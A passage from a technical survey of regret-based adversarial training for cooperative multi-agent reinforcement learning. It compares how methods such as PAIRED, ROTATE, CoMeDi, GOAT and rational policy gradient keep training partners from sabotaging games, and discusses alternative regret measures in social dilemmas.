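| **A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | −1, −1 |

PAIRED's partner played E, even though the student earns −1 against E whatever it does and so has zero regret there. A partner maximising exact regret would choose C or D instead, because every student policy has a regret of at least 1 against at least one of them.

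The partners probably sabotaged the task because the antagonist was a poor substitute for the best response. Whenever the antagonist does worse than the student, estimated regret is negative, and the partner can raise it to zero by spoiling the game for both the student and the antagonist. *ROTATE* trains each new partner and its best response from scratch, and its charts show estimated regret starting below zero each time. A better antagonist would remove this incentive, but the partner would still have an incentive to sabotage only the student.

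### What a student can learn from a saboteur

Once a partner starts to sabotage the game, the student earns little reward whatever it does, so it can't learn from its rewards which actions are better. It can learn only from earlier play, by finding out which of its moves triggered the sabotage, and even that may not help with the next partner.

The sabotage game shows the difference between an unfamiliar convention and a handshake. Suppose one partner always plays H and another always plays T. A student that doesn't know which it has met can guess in the first round and copy the partner afterwards. It earns 5 if it guesses right and 4 if wrong, so its average regret is 0.5. Now suppose each partner switches to S after a mismatch. A wrong guess then earns −1, and average regret rises to 3. Training cannot reduce this regret, because the student has to guess before it has any information about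 its partner. The student can learn to watch and adapt with the first pair of partners, but the second pair's switch to S after a wrong guess leaves it no chance to use that skill.

Training with saboteurs also prepares the student for partners it is unlikely to meet, since *ROTATE* assumes that real teammates act in good faith.

Lauffer and colleagues' results with PAIRED suggest that such training isn't completely worthless. In their test, two agents collect red or green coins and earn 1 point if they meet with matching colours, but neither can see where the other is. The student trained with PAIRED averaged only 0.13 by the end of training, while agents trained by self-play reached 0.98. Lauffer and colleagues then trained new partners to expose each student's weaknesses without sabotage:

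| Student's training | Partner that minimises the student's payoff | Partner that maximises its regret |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Self-play | 0.96 | 0.16 |

The PAIRED student did better in its worst case than the self-play student. But it earned only about as much as an agent choosing a colour at random, so it may have learned to hedge without learning to coordinate.

#### Why mazes do not have this problem

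A typical environment generator sets features such as walls and a goal before the game starts, and can't change them in response to the student's moves. A partner acts throughout the game, so its reactions help determine what each of the student's moves leads to. Training the partner to maximise regret therefore makes those reactions work against that particular student.

*ROTATE* gives this as the reason that methods that set only the starting state avoid sabotage. The distinction depends on what the generator can build. If it could place a trapdoor beside every step of the antagonist's route, it could punish departures from that route much as a partner can. It has far less scope to do so with ordinary walls.

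### Two definitions of sabotage

Earlier researchers treated sabotage as a behaviour in which a partner minimises the team's return whenever it plays with anyone but its best response. *ROTATE* instead treats sabotage as a property of the training objective. An objective encourages sabotage if a partner can score higher by playing so badly in situations it reaches with the student that no teammate could do well from then on. If another teammate could still succeed from the same position, the student's low score comes from not knowing the partner's convention, not from sabotage.

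The paper illustrates this with a robot chef in a narrow kitchen. The robot cooks well, but if anyone comes too close, it stops for the rest of the game and blocks the corridor. The best partner for this robot keeps its distance and never triggers the stop. The robot might have learned the same behaviour from an objective that puts safety first or from one that rewards the student's regret, but only the second objective encourages sabotage.

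Lauffer and colleagues also blame the objective, but they define "self-sabotage" as irrational behaviour, in which an agent acts against its own interests in the underlying game. They count a policy as rational if it is a best response to at least one policy that the co-player might use. Because this test uses the agent's own payoff, it applies to mixed-motive games as well as to teams.

Neither test implies the other, as the examples above show:

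| Partner | Best response to some teammate? | Competent in every situation it reaches with the student? |
|---|---|---|
| Plays Y in the game with payoffs 5, 1, 5 and 0 | No | Only if the threshold is 1 or lower |
| Plays D for 0.9 or −1 | No | Only if the threshold is 0.9 or lower |
| Plays H, then S after a mismatch | Yes | No |
| Robot chef that stops when approached | Yes, if its cooking can't be improved | No |

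Playing Y or D is never a best response, because X or C earns more whatever the teammate does. The partner that plays S after a mismatch is a best response to a teammate that always plays H, because the two never mismatch and earn the full 5 points. The rationality test can therefore miss sabotage in situations that never arise with the chosen teammate. The competence test catches that kind of sabotage, but it can miss a small sacrifice that harms the student a great deal. It also accepts a merely adequate cook, which the rationality test would reject if better cooking would help every possible teammate.

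## Constraints that keep regret-maximising partners willing to cooperate

There are three main ways to reward a partner for the student's regret without encouraging sabotage. The trainer can also reward the partner for staying competent, accept only partners that are a best response to some policy, or look for difficult partners in a pool whose members already know how to cooperate. The first two have produced better students than unconstrained regret in most shared-reward tests, and the third has done well with human players. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, a partner can satisfy both of the first two constraints and still exploit the student.

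### Paying partners to stay competent

Write V_best for the team's payoff when the partner plays with its best response, and V_student for the payoff when it plays with the student, so that regret is V_best − V_student. The simplest constraint in *ROTATE* adds a bonus for competence, with a weight λ:

(V_best − V_student) + λ · V_best.

The partner can then lose more reward than it gains by playing badly. In the single-round game, the partner's move X always earns the team 5 points, and Y earns 1 or 0 depending on the student's reply. If the student always makes the worse reply to Y, then Y gives the partner a total of 1 + λ, from a regret of 1 and a bonus of λ. X gives it no regret and a bonus of 5λ, which is the higher total when λ is above 1/4.

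A theorem in the same paper generalises this. Let R_max be the most that any partner can earn with its best response, and R_min the least that the student can earn with any partner. A partner that maximises the sum above must satisfy

V_best ≥ [λ/(λ + 1)] · R_max + [1/(λ + 1)] · R_min.

With λ = 1, the partner's competence is at least halfway between R_min and R_max, and this minimum rises towards R_max as λ grows. To guarantee a competence of K, the trainer needs a λ of at least (K − R_min)/(R_max − K). In the example, where R_max is 5 and R_min is 0, ruling out Y requires a K just above 1 and so a λ just above 1/4, as before.

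A partner that gives up only a little competence is much harder to deter. In Lauffer and colleagues' game with the moves C, D and E, if the student always plays B, a partner that switches from C to D raises the student's regret by 0.9 and lowers its own bonus by only 0.1λ. C scores higher only if λ is above 9, when competence counts for far more than regret.

#### Measuring regret from every position

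A bonus measured from the start of the game also misses sabotage that never comes up with the best response. *ROTATE* therefore measures both regret and competence from the positions that arise during play. Its full objective for the partner is equivalent to

E_student[V_best − V_student] + E_best[V_best − V_student] + λ₁ · E_student[V_best] + λ₂ · E_best[V_best].

E_student averages over positions that arise when the partner plays with the student, and E_best averages over positions that arise when it plays with the best response. V_best and V_student now mean the payoff still to come from each position.

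The first term rewards regret in the positions the student reaches itself. For the second, the student takes over partway through a game that the best response began. This makes handshakes less useful, since the best response may have given the signal before the student takes over. The last two terms reward the partner for playing in a way that still lets a suitable teammate succeed.

Suppose that after a collision, a partner that keeps cooking could still make four soups with the best response or two with the student. At one point per soup, that position adds (4 − 2) + 4λ₁ to the partner's score. If the partner blocks the kitchen instead, no soup can be served and the position adds 0. Blocking still lowers the student's payoff from earlier positions, which raises regret there, so the weights must be large enough to outweigh that gain. In the sabotage game, λ₁ = 3 alone brought the average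 probability of sabotage to zero, while λ₂ = 5 alone left it at 0.08. This makes sense because λ₁ is the weight on positions reached with the student, where the partner gains from sabotage.

A second theorem gives the competence guaranteed by the full objective. Writing Λ for λ₁ + λ₂,

average V_best ≥ [Λ/(Λ + 2)] · R′_max + [2/(Λ + 2)] · R′_min.

The average on the left covers both kinds of position, and those reached with the student make up (λ₁ + 1)/(Λ + 2) of the total. R′_max is the highest average V_best that any partner can achieve over the positions it leads to, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂. R′_min is the lowest average V_student that any partner can cause, with the two kinds of position weighted equally. If both weights are 1, the floor is again halfway between R′_min and R′_max.

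Because this is an average, a partner could still be hopeless in a few positions. The theorem also assumes that training finds the partner that exactly maximises the objective, which it may not do. Of 30 partners trained for the apple-gathering game, two stood idle and scored nothing with anyone.

#### How the student trains

*ROTATE* alternates between two phases. In the first, it freezes the student and trains a new partner from scratch, together with a best response to that partner. To get data from the middle of a game, it either resets the game to a stored position or swaps a player partway through. It then adds the partner to a collection. In the second phase, the student trains with partners drawn from this collection with equal probability.

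Drawing the most difficult partners more often could keep the student training with partners whose regret no training can remove. Drawing all partners equally often still puts some pressure on the student to remember old conventions, because the next partner can revive any that the student has forgotten.

When the student trained only with the newest partner instead of the whole collection, it did worse with unfamiliar partners in every task except the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen. The paper attributes this to the student forgetting earlier conventions, which can leave the two cycling through the same conventions. AlphaStar and its predecessors kept frozen copies of earlier agents to address the same problem.

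The finished collection of partners is also useful for training other students. A new student trained with the whole collection from the start did about as well as the original in three of the six tasks and worse in the other three, so training with the partners does more than correct the original student's mistakes.

### Results in Overcooked and Level-Based Foraging

The six benchmark tasks are the apple-gathering game, called Level-Based Foraging, and five standard Overcooked kitchens. For each task, the experimenters assembled 9 to 13 competent test partners that the students had not met. Some came from ordinary reinforcement learning, some from a method that seeks diverse partners, and some were programmed by hand. The table gives average results over six training runs, as the percentage of apples eaten or as points in Overcooked, where a soup is worth 20:

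| Training method | Foraging | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ROTATE* | 89.5 | 175.1 | 251.7 | 83.2 | 115.5 | 107.0 |
| CoMeDi | 85.8 | 145.2 | 168.3 | 71.7 | 111.6 | 103.5 |
| Fictitious co-play | 77.9 | 129.0 | 181.6 | 72.1 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| PAIRED | 63.8 | 85.8 | 186.2 | 75.3 | 101.6 | 50.5 |
| Payoff-minimising partners | 19.0 | 107.9 | 258.6 | 64.6 | 77.9 | 36.3 |

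Fictitious co-play trains the student with separately trained self-play agents and earlier versions of those agents. CoMeDi, by Sarkar and colleagues, generates diverse partners. Two other methods in the comparison did not come first in any task.

*ROTATE* had both the highest average and the best result with its least suitable test partner in five of the six tasks. The exception, Asymmetric Advantages, gives each cook a separate half of the kitchen with everything needed to make soup, and the cooks share only the pots on the counter between them. Even a hostile partner can't stop the student from working there, so training with payoff-minimising partners teaches self-reliance, which is enough to earn a good score. Training with payoff-minimising partners came last in Forced Coordination and Level-Based Foraging, where the student needs its partner's help.

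The gap between *ROTATE* and PAIRED can't be attributed to the competence terms alone, because PAIRED also trains its student, partner and antagonist at the same time and keeps no collection of earlier partners. The comparisons with partners trained on ordinary regret change only the partner's objective, so they are better evidence for those terms.

The experimenters also tested the students with imitations of human players, built from recordings of people playing Overcooked. They scored each student as a fraction of what the imitation earned when paired with a copy of itself. *ROTATE* scored highest in two of the five kitchens and at least 0.61 in all of them. CoMeDi's lowest score was 0.43, and the payoff-minimising method's was 0.25. No people took part in this test, and an imitation may not adapt to the student as a person would.

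#### How cooperative should a training partner be?

Raising the competence weights made the student's training partners easier to work with, so its scores in training tended to rise. Its scores with new partners did not always improve. Those scores were best with the highest weights in Level-Based Foraging, Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, but with intermediate weights in Counter Circuit, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination. In those last three layouts, the most cooperative partners may have been less useful for training because they accommodated the student's habits instead of exposing it to new ones.

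The partners from Counter Circuit give some idea of how a good teacher behaves. A cluster analysis of their behaviour found seven conventions, including passing onions over the counter, receiving them on the other side, always walking clockwise, and doing the whole job alone. None of the partners blocked the kitchen or hoarded ingredients.

How well the method ranks such partners is less certain, because it depends on how good the trained best responses are. The experimenters trained new best responses for five Counter Circuit partners, with twice the usual amount of training. These scored only 0.9 points higher than the originals on average, but one scored 23 points higher, so the original training had understated that partner's regret by at least that much. Another scored 29 points lower, so even double the training does not reliably find a best response. Regret in Counter Circuit peaked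 at 25 to 50 points, so the error for a single partner can be about as large as the regret.

### Mixed play

CoMeDi deals with sabotage in a related way, but it builds its partners before the student starts training. It trains them one at a time. Each new agent learns to score well with its own copy and badly with whichever earlier agent it works with best. On its own, this objective would reward handshakes, so CoMeDi adds a third kind of game, called mixed play:

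own-copy payoff + λ_MP · mixed-play payoff − λ_XP · payoff with the earlier agent.

In a mixed-play game, each of the teammate's early moves comes at random from either a copy of the agent or the earlier agent. At a random point the copy takes over for the rest of the game, and only that part counts. The agent therefore cannot be sure from an unusual position that it is playing with the earlier agent, and if it sabotages play in such positions, it loses reward whenever its copy has to continue from them.

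Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, measured how well this works in a simple task. Two agents have to meet at one of four checkpoints, and the game ends early if either of them leaves the arena. Leaving is an easy form of sabotage. The researchers trained eight agents with each method and paired each agent with those trained before it:

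| Method | Average share of games ending in sabotage | Share for the eighth agent |
|---|---|---|
| No protection against sabotage (LIPO) | 59% | 65% |
| CoMeDi | 9% | 57% |
| Simulated continuations (XPM-Sim) | 1% | 0% |

CoMeDi's first six agents never sabotaged a game, but the seventh sabotaged 17.5% of its games and the eighth 57%. The later agents may have run out of new places to meet, because there were only four checkpoints. If so, mixed play works while agents can still find real differences, but becomes less reliable once sabotage is the only way left to be incompatible.

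Loo and colleagues' own method, XPM-Sim, uses a model of the environment to simulate how an agent and its copy would continue from positions reached with other agents, and rewards the agent for doing well there. XPM-Sim can start from any switching point in a mixed-play game, while CoMeDi checks only one per game. Its reward is close to the λ₁ term in *ROTATE*, which also rewards competence in positions reached with the wrong teammate. *ROTATE* also tested mixed play inside its own training loop and found that its own objective produced better students in every task except Asymmetric Advantages.

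A version of XPM-Sim that learns its model of the environment also produced partners for Overcooked. In Cramped Room, they served an average of 10.2 soups with copies of themselves and 0.4 with each other. Loo and colleagues treat such a wide gap as a sign of diversity, but Lauffer and colleagues' CoMeDi agents produced a gap of 220 to 2 in the same kitchen by blocking the plate dispenser. Telling whether the XPM-Sim partners do the same would take videos of play, not just scores.

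Lauffer and colleagues also identify a case where mixed play cannot help. A single-round game has no earlier play to mix, so an agent that prefers D to C because D hurts the wrong teammate more will still choose D, and it doesn't need to recognise anybody to do so.

### Requiring a best response to somebody

Lauffer and colleagues' test of rationality works even in a single round. They turn it into a constraint, so that a partner c may pursue any objective O, including the student's regret, as long as it passes the test:

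maximise O(c) subject to: c is a best response to some policy π′.

This excludes D outright, where a competence bonus would need a weight above 9.

Checking directly whether a neural network is a best response to anything would be impractical. Lauffer and colleagues instead give each partner a private training companion, called a manipulator. The partner learns only to maximise its own payoff in games with the manipulator, so it moves towards a best response to whatever the manipulator does. The manipulator receives the adversarial objective. It can influence the student's regret only by changing what the partner finds it worthwhile to learn. Each update, in a method they call rational policy gradient, has four steps:

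1. A temporary copy of the partner takes one or more learning steps towards a best response to the manipulator.
2. The updated copy plays the games that determine the objective, such as those with the student.
3. The manipulator changes its behaviour in the direction that would have made the copy's learning raise the objective more.
4. The real partner takes one ordinary learning step with the manipulator.

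The third step requires calculating how a change in the manipulator's play alters the partner's learning, and how that in turn alters the result. After training, the manipulator is no longer needed.

PAIRED-RPG applies this constraint to regret. As in PAIRED, the student and the antagonist each learn to earn as much as possible with the partner, but the manipulator receives the antagonist's payoff minus the student's. In the mixed-motive game where PAIRED's partner chose E and everyone lost a point, the constraint rules out E because the partner's best response is C to A and D to B. To get the partner to play D, the manipulator plays B. PAIRED-RPG settled on one of the game's two equilibria, A with C or B with D, while PAIRED's partner kept choosing E.

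#### Results with rational partners

The main test of PAIRED-RPG is the game of matching coin colours. Lauffer and colleagues used manipulators to train the partners that tested each finished student:

| Student's training | Score in training | With a payoff-minimising partner | With a regret-maximising partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| PAIRED-RPG | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
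| Payoff-minimising partner with a manipulator | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

PAIRED-RPG did best against the regret-maximising partner and kept most of the score that self-play reached in training. The rationality constraint thus let the student learn from an adversarial partner, which ordinary PAIRED had mostly failed to do.

The size of the improvement is harder to judge. The search for a payoff-minimising partner left the self-play student with 0.96, but it missed a rational partner, found by the other search, that held the same student to 0.16. Both searches may have missed difficult partners for PAIRED-RPG too. A student that can't react to its partner can't guarantee more than 0.5 in this game, because a partner that collects only the colour the student favours less is a best response to some co-player. Scores of 0.84 and 0.85 therefore mean either that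 the searches missed the worst partner or that the student found some way to react, perhaps by noticing which coins had disappeared.

The method also exposes weaknesses in agents that seem to have mastered a task. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with a rational partner that the manipulator had shaped to lower its score. The agent expected both cooks to move clockwise round the kitchen, but the partner went anticlockwise, and each waited for the other to get out of the way. Walking anticlockwise is a sensible convention that the student could learn to accommodate, unlike blocking the plate dispenser.

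Adding manipulators has drawbacks. In one set of experiments, it made training about three times slower. The estimates needed for the third step are noisy and require large batches of games. There is also no proof that training ends with a partner that is a best response to anything. The manipulator can also cheat by making the partner's training so unlike its real games that the partner plays badly in them. Lauffer and colleagues counter this by including a small proportion of the real games in the partner's training, but too many real games would leave the manipulator with no influence.

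### What the two constraints allow in mixed-motive games

The rationality and competence constraints both exclude play that harms the player responsible for it. Exploitation usually benefits the exploiter, so it can satisfy both.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting in every round is a best response to an unconditional cooperator, so a constant defector is rational. Whether it is also competent depends on whose payoff counts, a question that doesn't arise when the team shares one reward. If only its own payoff counts, the defector meets every achievable threshold, because it can earn 15 points in three rounds with an unconditional cooperator, the most any player can earn in the game.

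The rationality constraint excludes the unconditional cooperator, because defecting in the last round would always earn it one point more. In a single-round game, the constraint excludes every partner except the defector. In three rounds, however, it allows a slightly different gullible partner, one that cooperates in the first two rounds whatever happens and defects in the third. This is a best response to tit-for-tat, against which it earns 4 + 4 + 5 = 13 points. A student can earn 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 by defecting against it throughout. A student that always cooperates, or one that plays tit-for-tat, earns only 8 against it and has a regret of 3, the same as against the unconditional cooperator. A regret-maximising teacher could therefore still use a rational, competent partner to teach exploitation.

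Bullying can also be rational. In the game of chicken, each player yields or dares. Both score 0 if both yield and −10 if both dare. If only one dares, it scores 1 and the other scores −1, so daring is the best response to a player that yields. When Lauffer and colleagues trained partners to minimise the student's payoff in this game, the partners always dared and the student learned to yield, with or without a manipulator.

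Selecting partners by regret would lead to a similar result. If the student dares with probability q, its regret is 1 − q against a partner that yields and 9q against one that dares. The larger of these is smallest at q = 1/10, so the minimax-regret student yields nine times out of ten and dares otherwise, which sometimes lets it take advantage of a partner that yields. Both partners are rational, since yielding is the best response to daring and vice versa.

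### Searching among ready-made partners

The remaining approach is to train the partners to cooperate before the search begins and then freeze them, so the search can't train any of them to sabotage this particular student. MAESTRO already uses frozen copies as co-players in competitive games.

RACCOON ("Regret-based Adaptive Curricula for Cooperation"; Erlebach and Cook, 2024) applies the idea to cooperation. *ROTATE* lists it among methods that use regret to decide how often a student meets each partner in a fixed training set, and *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (2025) similarly describes it as choosing partners adaptively from a population. In slides on their own method, Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) credit RACCOON with the concept of cooperative regret.

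When the set of partners is fixed, the teacher controls how often the student meets each partner but not what the partners do. The student encounters sabotage only if some partner in the set already practises it. The set also limits what the student can prepare for, however well the teacher chooses from it. For example, if all the cooks in the set walk clockwise, no selection among them will prepare the student for one that walks anticlockwise.

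#### Regret inside a generative model

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to enlarge the pool of partners without letting them learn to sabotage. The method, GOAT, starts with simulated Overcooked players trained to cooperate in varied ways. It records 100,000 games between them and trains a generative model on the recordings. The model learns to summarise a player's style as a list of 16 numbers and to turn any list of this kind back into a player. New lists produce players whose styles blend or fall between those in the recordings.

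The model is then frozen. A small adversary network proposes lists of numbers, and the model turns each one into a partner. That partner plays one game with its own copy and another with the student. The adversary's reward is

V(partner, its own copy) − V(partner, student).

The adversary can change which partner appears but not how the model turns numbers into behaviour. A penalty and fixed limits keep the adversary near the region where the model works well. The student learns to maximise its reward with the partners it meets.

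This reward compares the student with a copy of the partner instead of the partner's best response, which avoids training a new best response for every partner. But it can miss regret when the two players need to act differently. *ROTATE* mentions a task in which two agents each fetch one of two objects and succeed only if the objects differ. A partner that always fetches the first object fails with its own copy but succeeds with anyone who fetches the second. Suppose success is worth 1 and the student also always fetches the first object. The student's true regret is 1, but GOAT's estimate is 0 − 0 = 0. The estimate could also overlook a cook who only passes onions and needs someone else to make the soup.

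##### Why low payoff was not enough

A frozen model can still produce useless partners. When Chaudhary and colleagues had the adversary minimise the student's payoff instead of maximising regret, it found partners that did not try to cooperate, including one that stood still in a corner. The adversary then kept returning to the same small region of the model. When rewarded for regret, it moved to new regions as training went on, presumably because the student had learned to handle the old ones. A partner that stands still earns nothing with its own copy either, so an adversary rewarded for regret has no incentive to choose it.

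The student trained by regret also scored higher with an imitation of a human player in Multi-Strategy Counter, a kitchen where the cooks can use onions or tomatoes. You and colleagues found the opposite when they compared low payoff with estimated regret in Overcooked. This may be because GOAT measures regret by comparing the results of two actual games, while You and colleagues' version of MAESTRO relied on the student's predictions. The generative model may also contain more partners that do nothing, which a payoff-minimising search would tend to select.

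##### Playing with people

Chaudhary and colleagues recruited 40 people online, and each played one round with each of six agents, in random order. One agent came from GOAT and the other five from earlier methods, including CoMeDi. The comparison with GAMMA is the most useful because GAMMA trains its student on random samples from the same kind of generative model, so comparing the two shows what the search by regret adds.

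In Multi-Strategy Counter, GOAT's agents scored 38% higher than the previous best method when paired with people. In Counter Circuit, a simpler kitchen, GOAT's scores did not differ significantly from those of GAMMA or of the method that had supplied the simulated players. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three methods were close to the best possible score. If they are right, searching by regret helps mainly when there are many ways to cooperate and random sampling is likely to miss some of them.

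The published significance tests probably overstate how certain these results are. One comparison has a p-value below 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is hard to reconcile with a study in which 40 people each played one round per agent. The test may have counted repeated measurements from the same game as independent. The 38% difference is still the most direct evidence that choosing cooperative partners by regret can help an agent work with people, although it comes from one kitchen.

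## Measuring regret in the partner's or the group's payoff

A student can still learn to betray a gullible partner in the prisoner's dilemma under a competence bonus or a rationality constraint, because both measure regret in the student's own payoff. A teacher could instead measure regret in the two players' combined payoff, or in the partner's alone. In the same game, these changes remove the incentive to exploit, but they can also train a student that anyone can exploit.

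### Adding the two payoffs together

The group payoff is the student's payoff plus the partner's, which *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) calls utilitarian welfare. Group regret is the highest group payoff that any student policy could reach with this partner, minus the group payoff the student reached. In a single round against a cooperator, cooperating yields a group payoff of 8 and defecting yields 5. Against a defector, cooperating yields 5, all of it for the partner, and defecting yields 2. Cooperating therefore adds three points to the group payoff whatever the partner does.

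Over three rounds, the group payoffs are as follows, with group regret in brackets:

| Student | Against cooperator | Against defector | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 24 (0) | 15 (0) | 24 (0) |
| Always defects | 15 (9) | 6 (9) | 9 (15) |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 24 (0) | 9 (6) | 24 (0) |

A student that always cooperates has no regret against any of the three partners, although it earns nothing against the defector. The tit-for-tat student has regret only against the defector, so the teacher would pair them until the student stopped retaliating. If regret were measured in the student's own payoff, the teacher would instead pair the tit-for-tat student with the cooperator and teach it to defect.

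Giving the partner's payoff less weight doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the group payoff is the student's payoff plus w times the partner's. Cooperating lowers the student's payoff by 1 point and raises the partner's by 4, whichever move the partner makes. It therefore raises the group payoff if w is above 1/4 and lowers it if w is below 1/4, so no single weight makes it best both to cooperate with a cooperator and to defect against a defector.

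Group regret can still favour punishing a partner that responds by cooperating. For example, a bully might defect until the student defects once, then cooperate for the rest of the game. Over ten rounds, this bully and an always-cooperating student earn 50 points together, but the total rises to 74 if the student defects in the first round and cooperates afterwards. If the pool includes such a bully, a student can keep its group regret to 3 or less against all four partners by cooperating first, answering an opening defection with one defection to see whether that helps, and then cooperating even if the partner keeps exploiting it.

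The benchmark also has to assume the partner's actual policy. *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2025) measures regret against the highest total payoff the agents could reach together, to assess a learning algorithm that every agent runs. A teacher using that measure would measure a regret of 3 points a round against a constant defector even when the student always cooperated. The teacher could then keep choosing the defector after the student had nothing left to learn from it.

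#### Language models trained on the sum

An experiment with language models produced agents much like the unconditional cooperator. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used a game in which two players repeatedly exchange messages and then divide ten coins. In each round the coins are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other, so the pair earns most if the player who values them more takes them all. Some agents trained on their own reward and others on the sum of both players' rewards. Average payoffs per round were:

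| Pairing | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents trained on the sum | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Two agents trained on their own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| Trained on the sum, with trained on own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |
| Advantage Alignment, with trained on own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 | 56.2 |

The agents trained on the sum may have done so badly against a greedy player because they had probably never met one in training. But the totals suggest that practice wouldn't have helped. The exploited agent and its exploiter earned 68.1 points together, more than two greedy agents did, so a student learning from the sum would have had no reason to resist.

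Advantage Alignment, the method in the last row, teaches reciprocity. It reinforces moves that help the other player if the agent has recently done better than expected, and discourages them if the agent has done worse. Two of these agents averaged 41.6 points each, and a new agent trained against a frozen one learned to cooperate with it. Two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play. The agent's self-protection against greedy players would count as a fault under group regret, because it lowers the total from 68.1 to 56.2. Self-protection helps when the other player learns from being punished, but a regret calculation that assumes a frozen partner leaves out this benefit.

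### Altruistic regret

Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, leave the student's payoff out altogether. They judge a newcomer to a cooperative population by how well its partner does:

Altruistic regret = sum over rounds t of [ B − u(t) ],

where u(t) is the partner's payoff in round t and B is a benchmark. To find B, take the Nash equilibria of a single round and discard any that is worse for both players than some other equilibrium. Those that remain are the Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria, and B is the lowest payoff that any of them gives the partner.

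*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations* (Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin, 2025), a later version of the paper, illustrates the setting with two surgeons who each choose a fast, balanced or cautious approach. Each scores 7 if both are cautious and 6 if both are balanced. These are the only equilibria without randomisation, and the first is better for both surgeons, so B is 7. If an AI assistant took the experienced surgeon's role and worked fast while its inexperienced partner was cautious, the partner would score 3, so altruistic regret for that operation would be 4.

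#### In the prisoner's dilemma

In the one-shot dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, so B is 1. Mutual cooperation would pay the partner 4, but it is not an equilibrium and so doesn't affect the benchmark. The three kinds of regret then give:

| Student's move | Partner's move | Regret in student's payoff | Group regret | Altruistic regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 | 0 | −3 |
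| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Of the three kinds of regret, only altruistic regret penalises defecting against a cooperator but not against a defector. A teacher maximising it would therefore pair a defecting student with the cooperator.

What the student would learn depends on whether it only has to bring regret down to zero or is trained to make regret as low as possible. Requiring only zero regret is lenient, since cooperating with a cooperator a quarter of the time already gives the partner an average of 1 point per round. It also allows reciprocity. Over three rounds, tit-for-tat gives the cooperator, the defector and the tit-for-tat partner 12, 7 and 12 points, all above the benchmark of 3. A student trained to make regret as low as possible would cooperate with everyone, including the defector, just as under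 group regret.

With this benchmark, a student can also bully its partner without incurring altruistic regret. In the game of chicken, a player that yields to a daring opponent scores −1 and the opponent scores 1. This outcome is a Pareto-optimal equilibrium and the worst one for the player that yields, so B is −1. A student that always dares against a partner that always yields therefore has an altruistic regret of zero.

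Selecting partners this way would also be a problem because B doesn't depend on what the partner can achieve with its actual policy. A partner that plays so badly that it always scores 0 has an altruistic regret of B in every round, whatever the student does. If B is positive, the teacher could keep choosing this partner, much as a payoff-minimising teacher keeps choosing an unsolvable maze. Replacing B with the highest payoff that any student could earn for this partner would remove the problem. But against a constant defector that maximum is 5, so a student that defected would have a regret of 4 and would learn to let the defector exploit it.

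#### Assumptions and guarantees

Loftin and colleagues avoid hopeless partners by making two assumptions about the population. Consistency means that a member's average external regret is very likely to be small, whoever it plays. Compatibility means that when two members meet, each is very likely to earn nearly as much as in some Pareto-optimal equilibrium.

Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, apply the same definition to AI assistants. They imagine a team lead whose assistant keeps allocating work unfairly. Her colleagues respond by no longer mentioning their personal constraints, a reaction that records of people working with each other might not contain. The paper argues that an assistant needs to allow for such adaptation, and explains why one assumption alone is not enough:

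- Members that are only consistent may have settled into a poor pattern of play. Even unlimited records of their games then wouldn't show a newcomer how to do better.
- Members that are only compatible may play grim trigger, so the newcomer would have to imitate them perfectly.

The 2024 paper quantifies the second case. If members identify each other by an opening sequence of k rounds with N actions, there are N²ᵏ possible sequences, or 1,024 with two actions and five rounds. If all are equally likely, a newcomer must have seen about 970 of them to keep its chance of failing below 5%.

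With both assumptions, the newcomer needs to imitate a member only for the first S rounds of a T-round game. It then commits to a strategy chosen so that the partner's best reply gives the partner at least as much as before. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the stated guarantee is that average altruistic regret per round is at most

2δ + δ(K) + [2(T − S)/T + 1] · ε.

Here ε is the shortfall that consistency and compatibility allow, and δ is the probability that a member exceeds it. K is the number of recorded games, and δ(K) is the cost of imperfect imitation:

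δ(K) = min{ S, N^(2(S+1)) · M · S² · log(K) / K },

where M is the number of possible sets of preferences. With two actions and two sets of preferences, bringing δ(K) down to 0.05 takes about 1.3 million games for three rounds of imitation and about 450 billion for ten. These amounts are sufficient rather than necessary, but they show why it helps to imitate only briefly.

The proof doesn't count the points that can be lost after the newcomer stops imitating the population. Suppose two players earn 1 point each when they choose the same action, and members of the population alternate between A and B. After ten rounds of successful imitation, the newcomer commits to A. The partner can keep alternating for another ten rounds and still have no external regret, because always playing A would have earned it only 5 points in the first ten. It loses 5 points in the second ten, an average of 0.05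 a round over a 100-round game, even if δ, δ(K) and ε are negligible. The strategy in the proof can therefore fall short of its guarantee, although the shortfall is small when imitation takes up little of the game.

The assumptions also limit how the theory applies to the prisoner's dilemma. Keeping external regret low in that game means defecting almost all the time, so the assumptions exclude unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players. A student that always defects meets the benchmark with the remaining partners.

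### What the teacher would need to know

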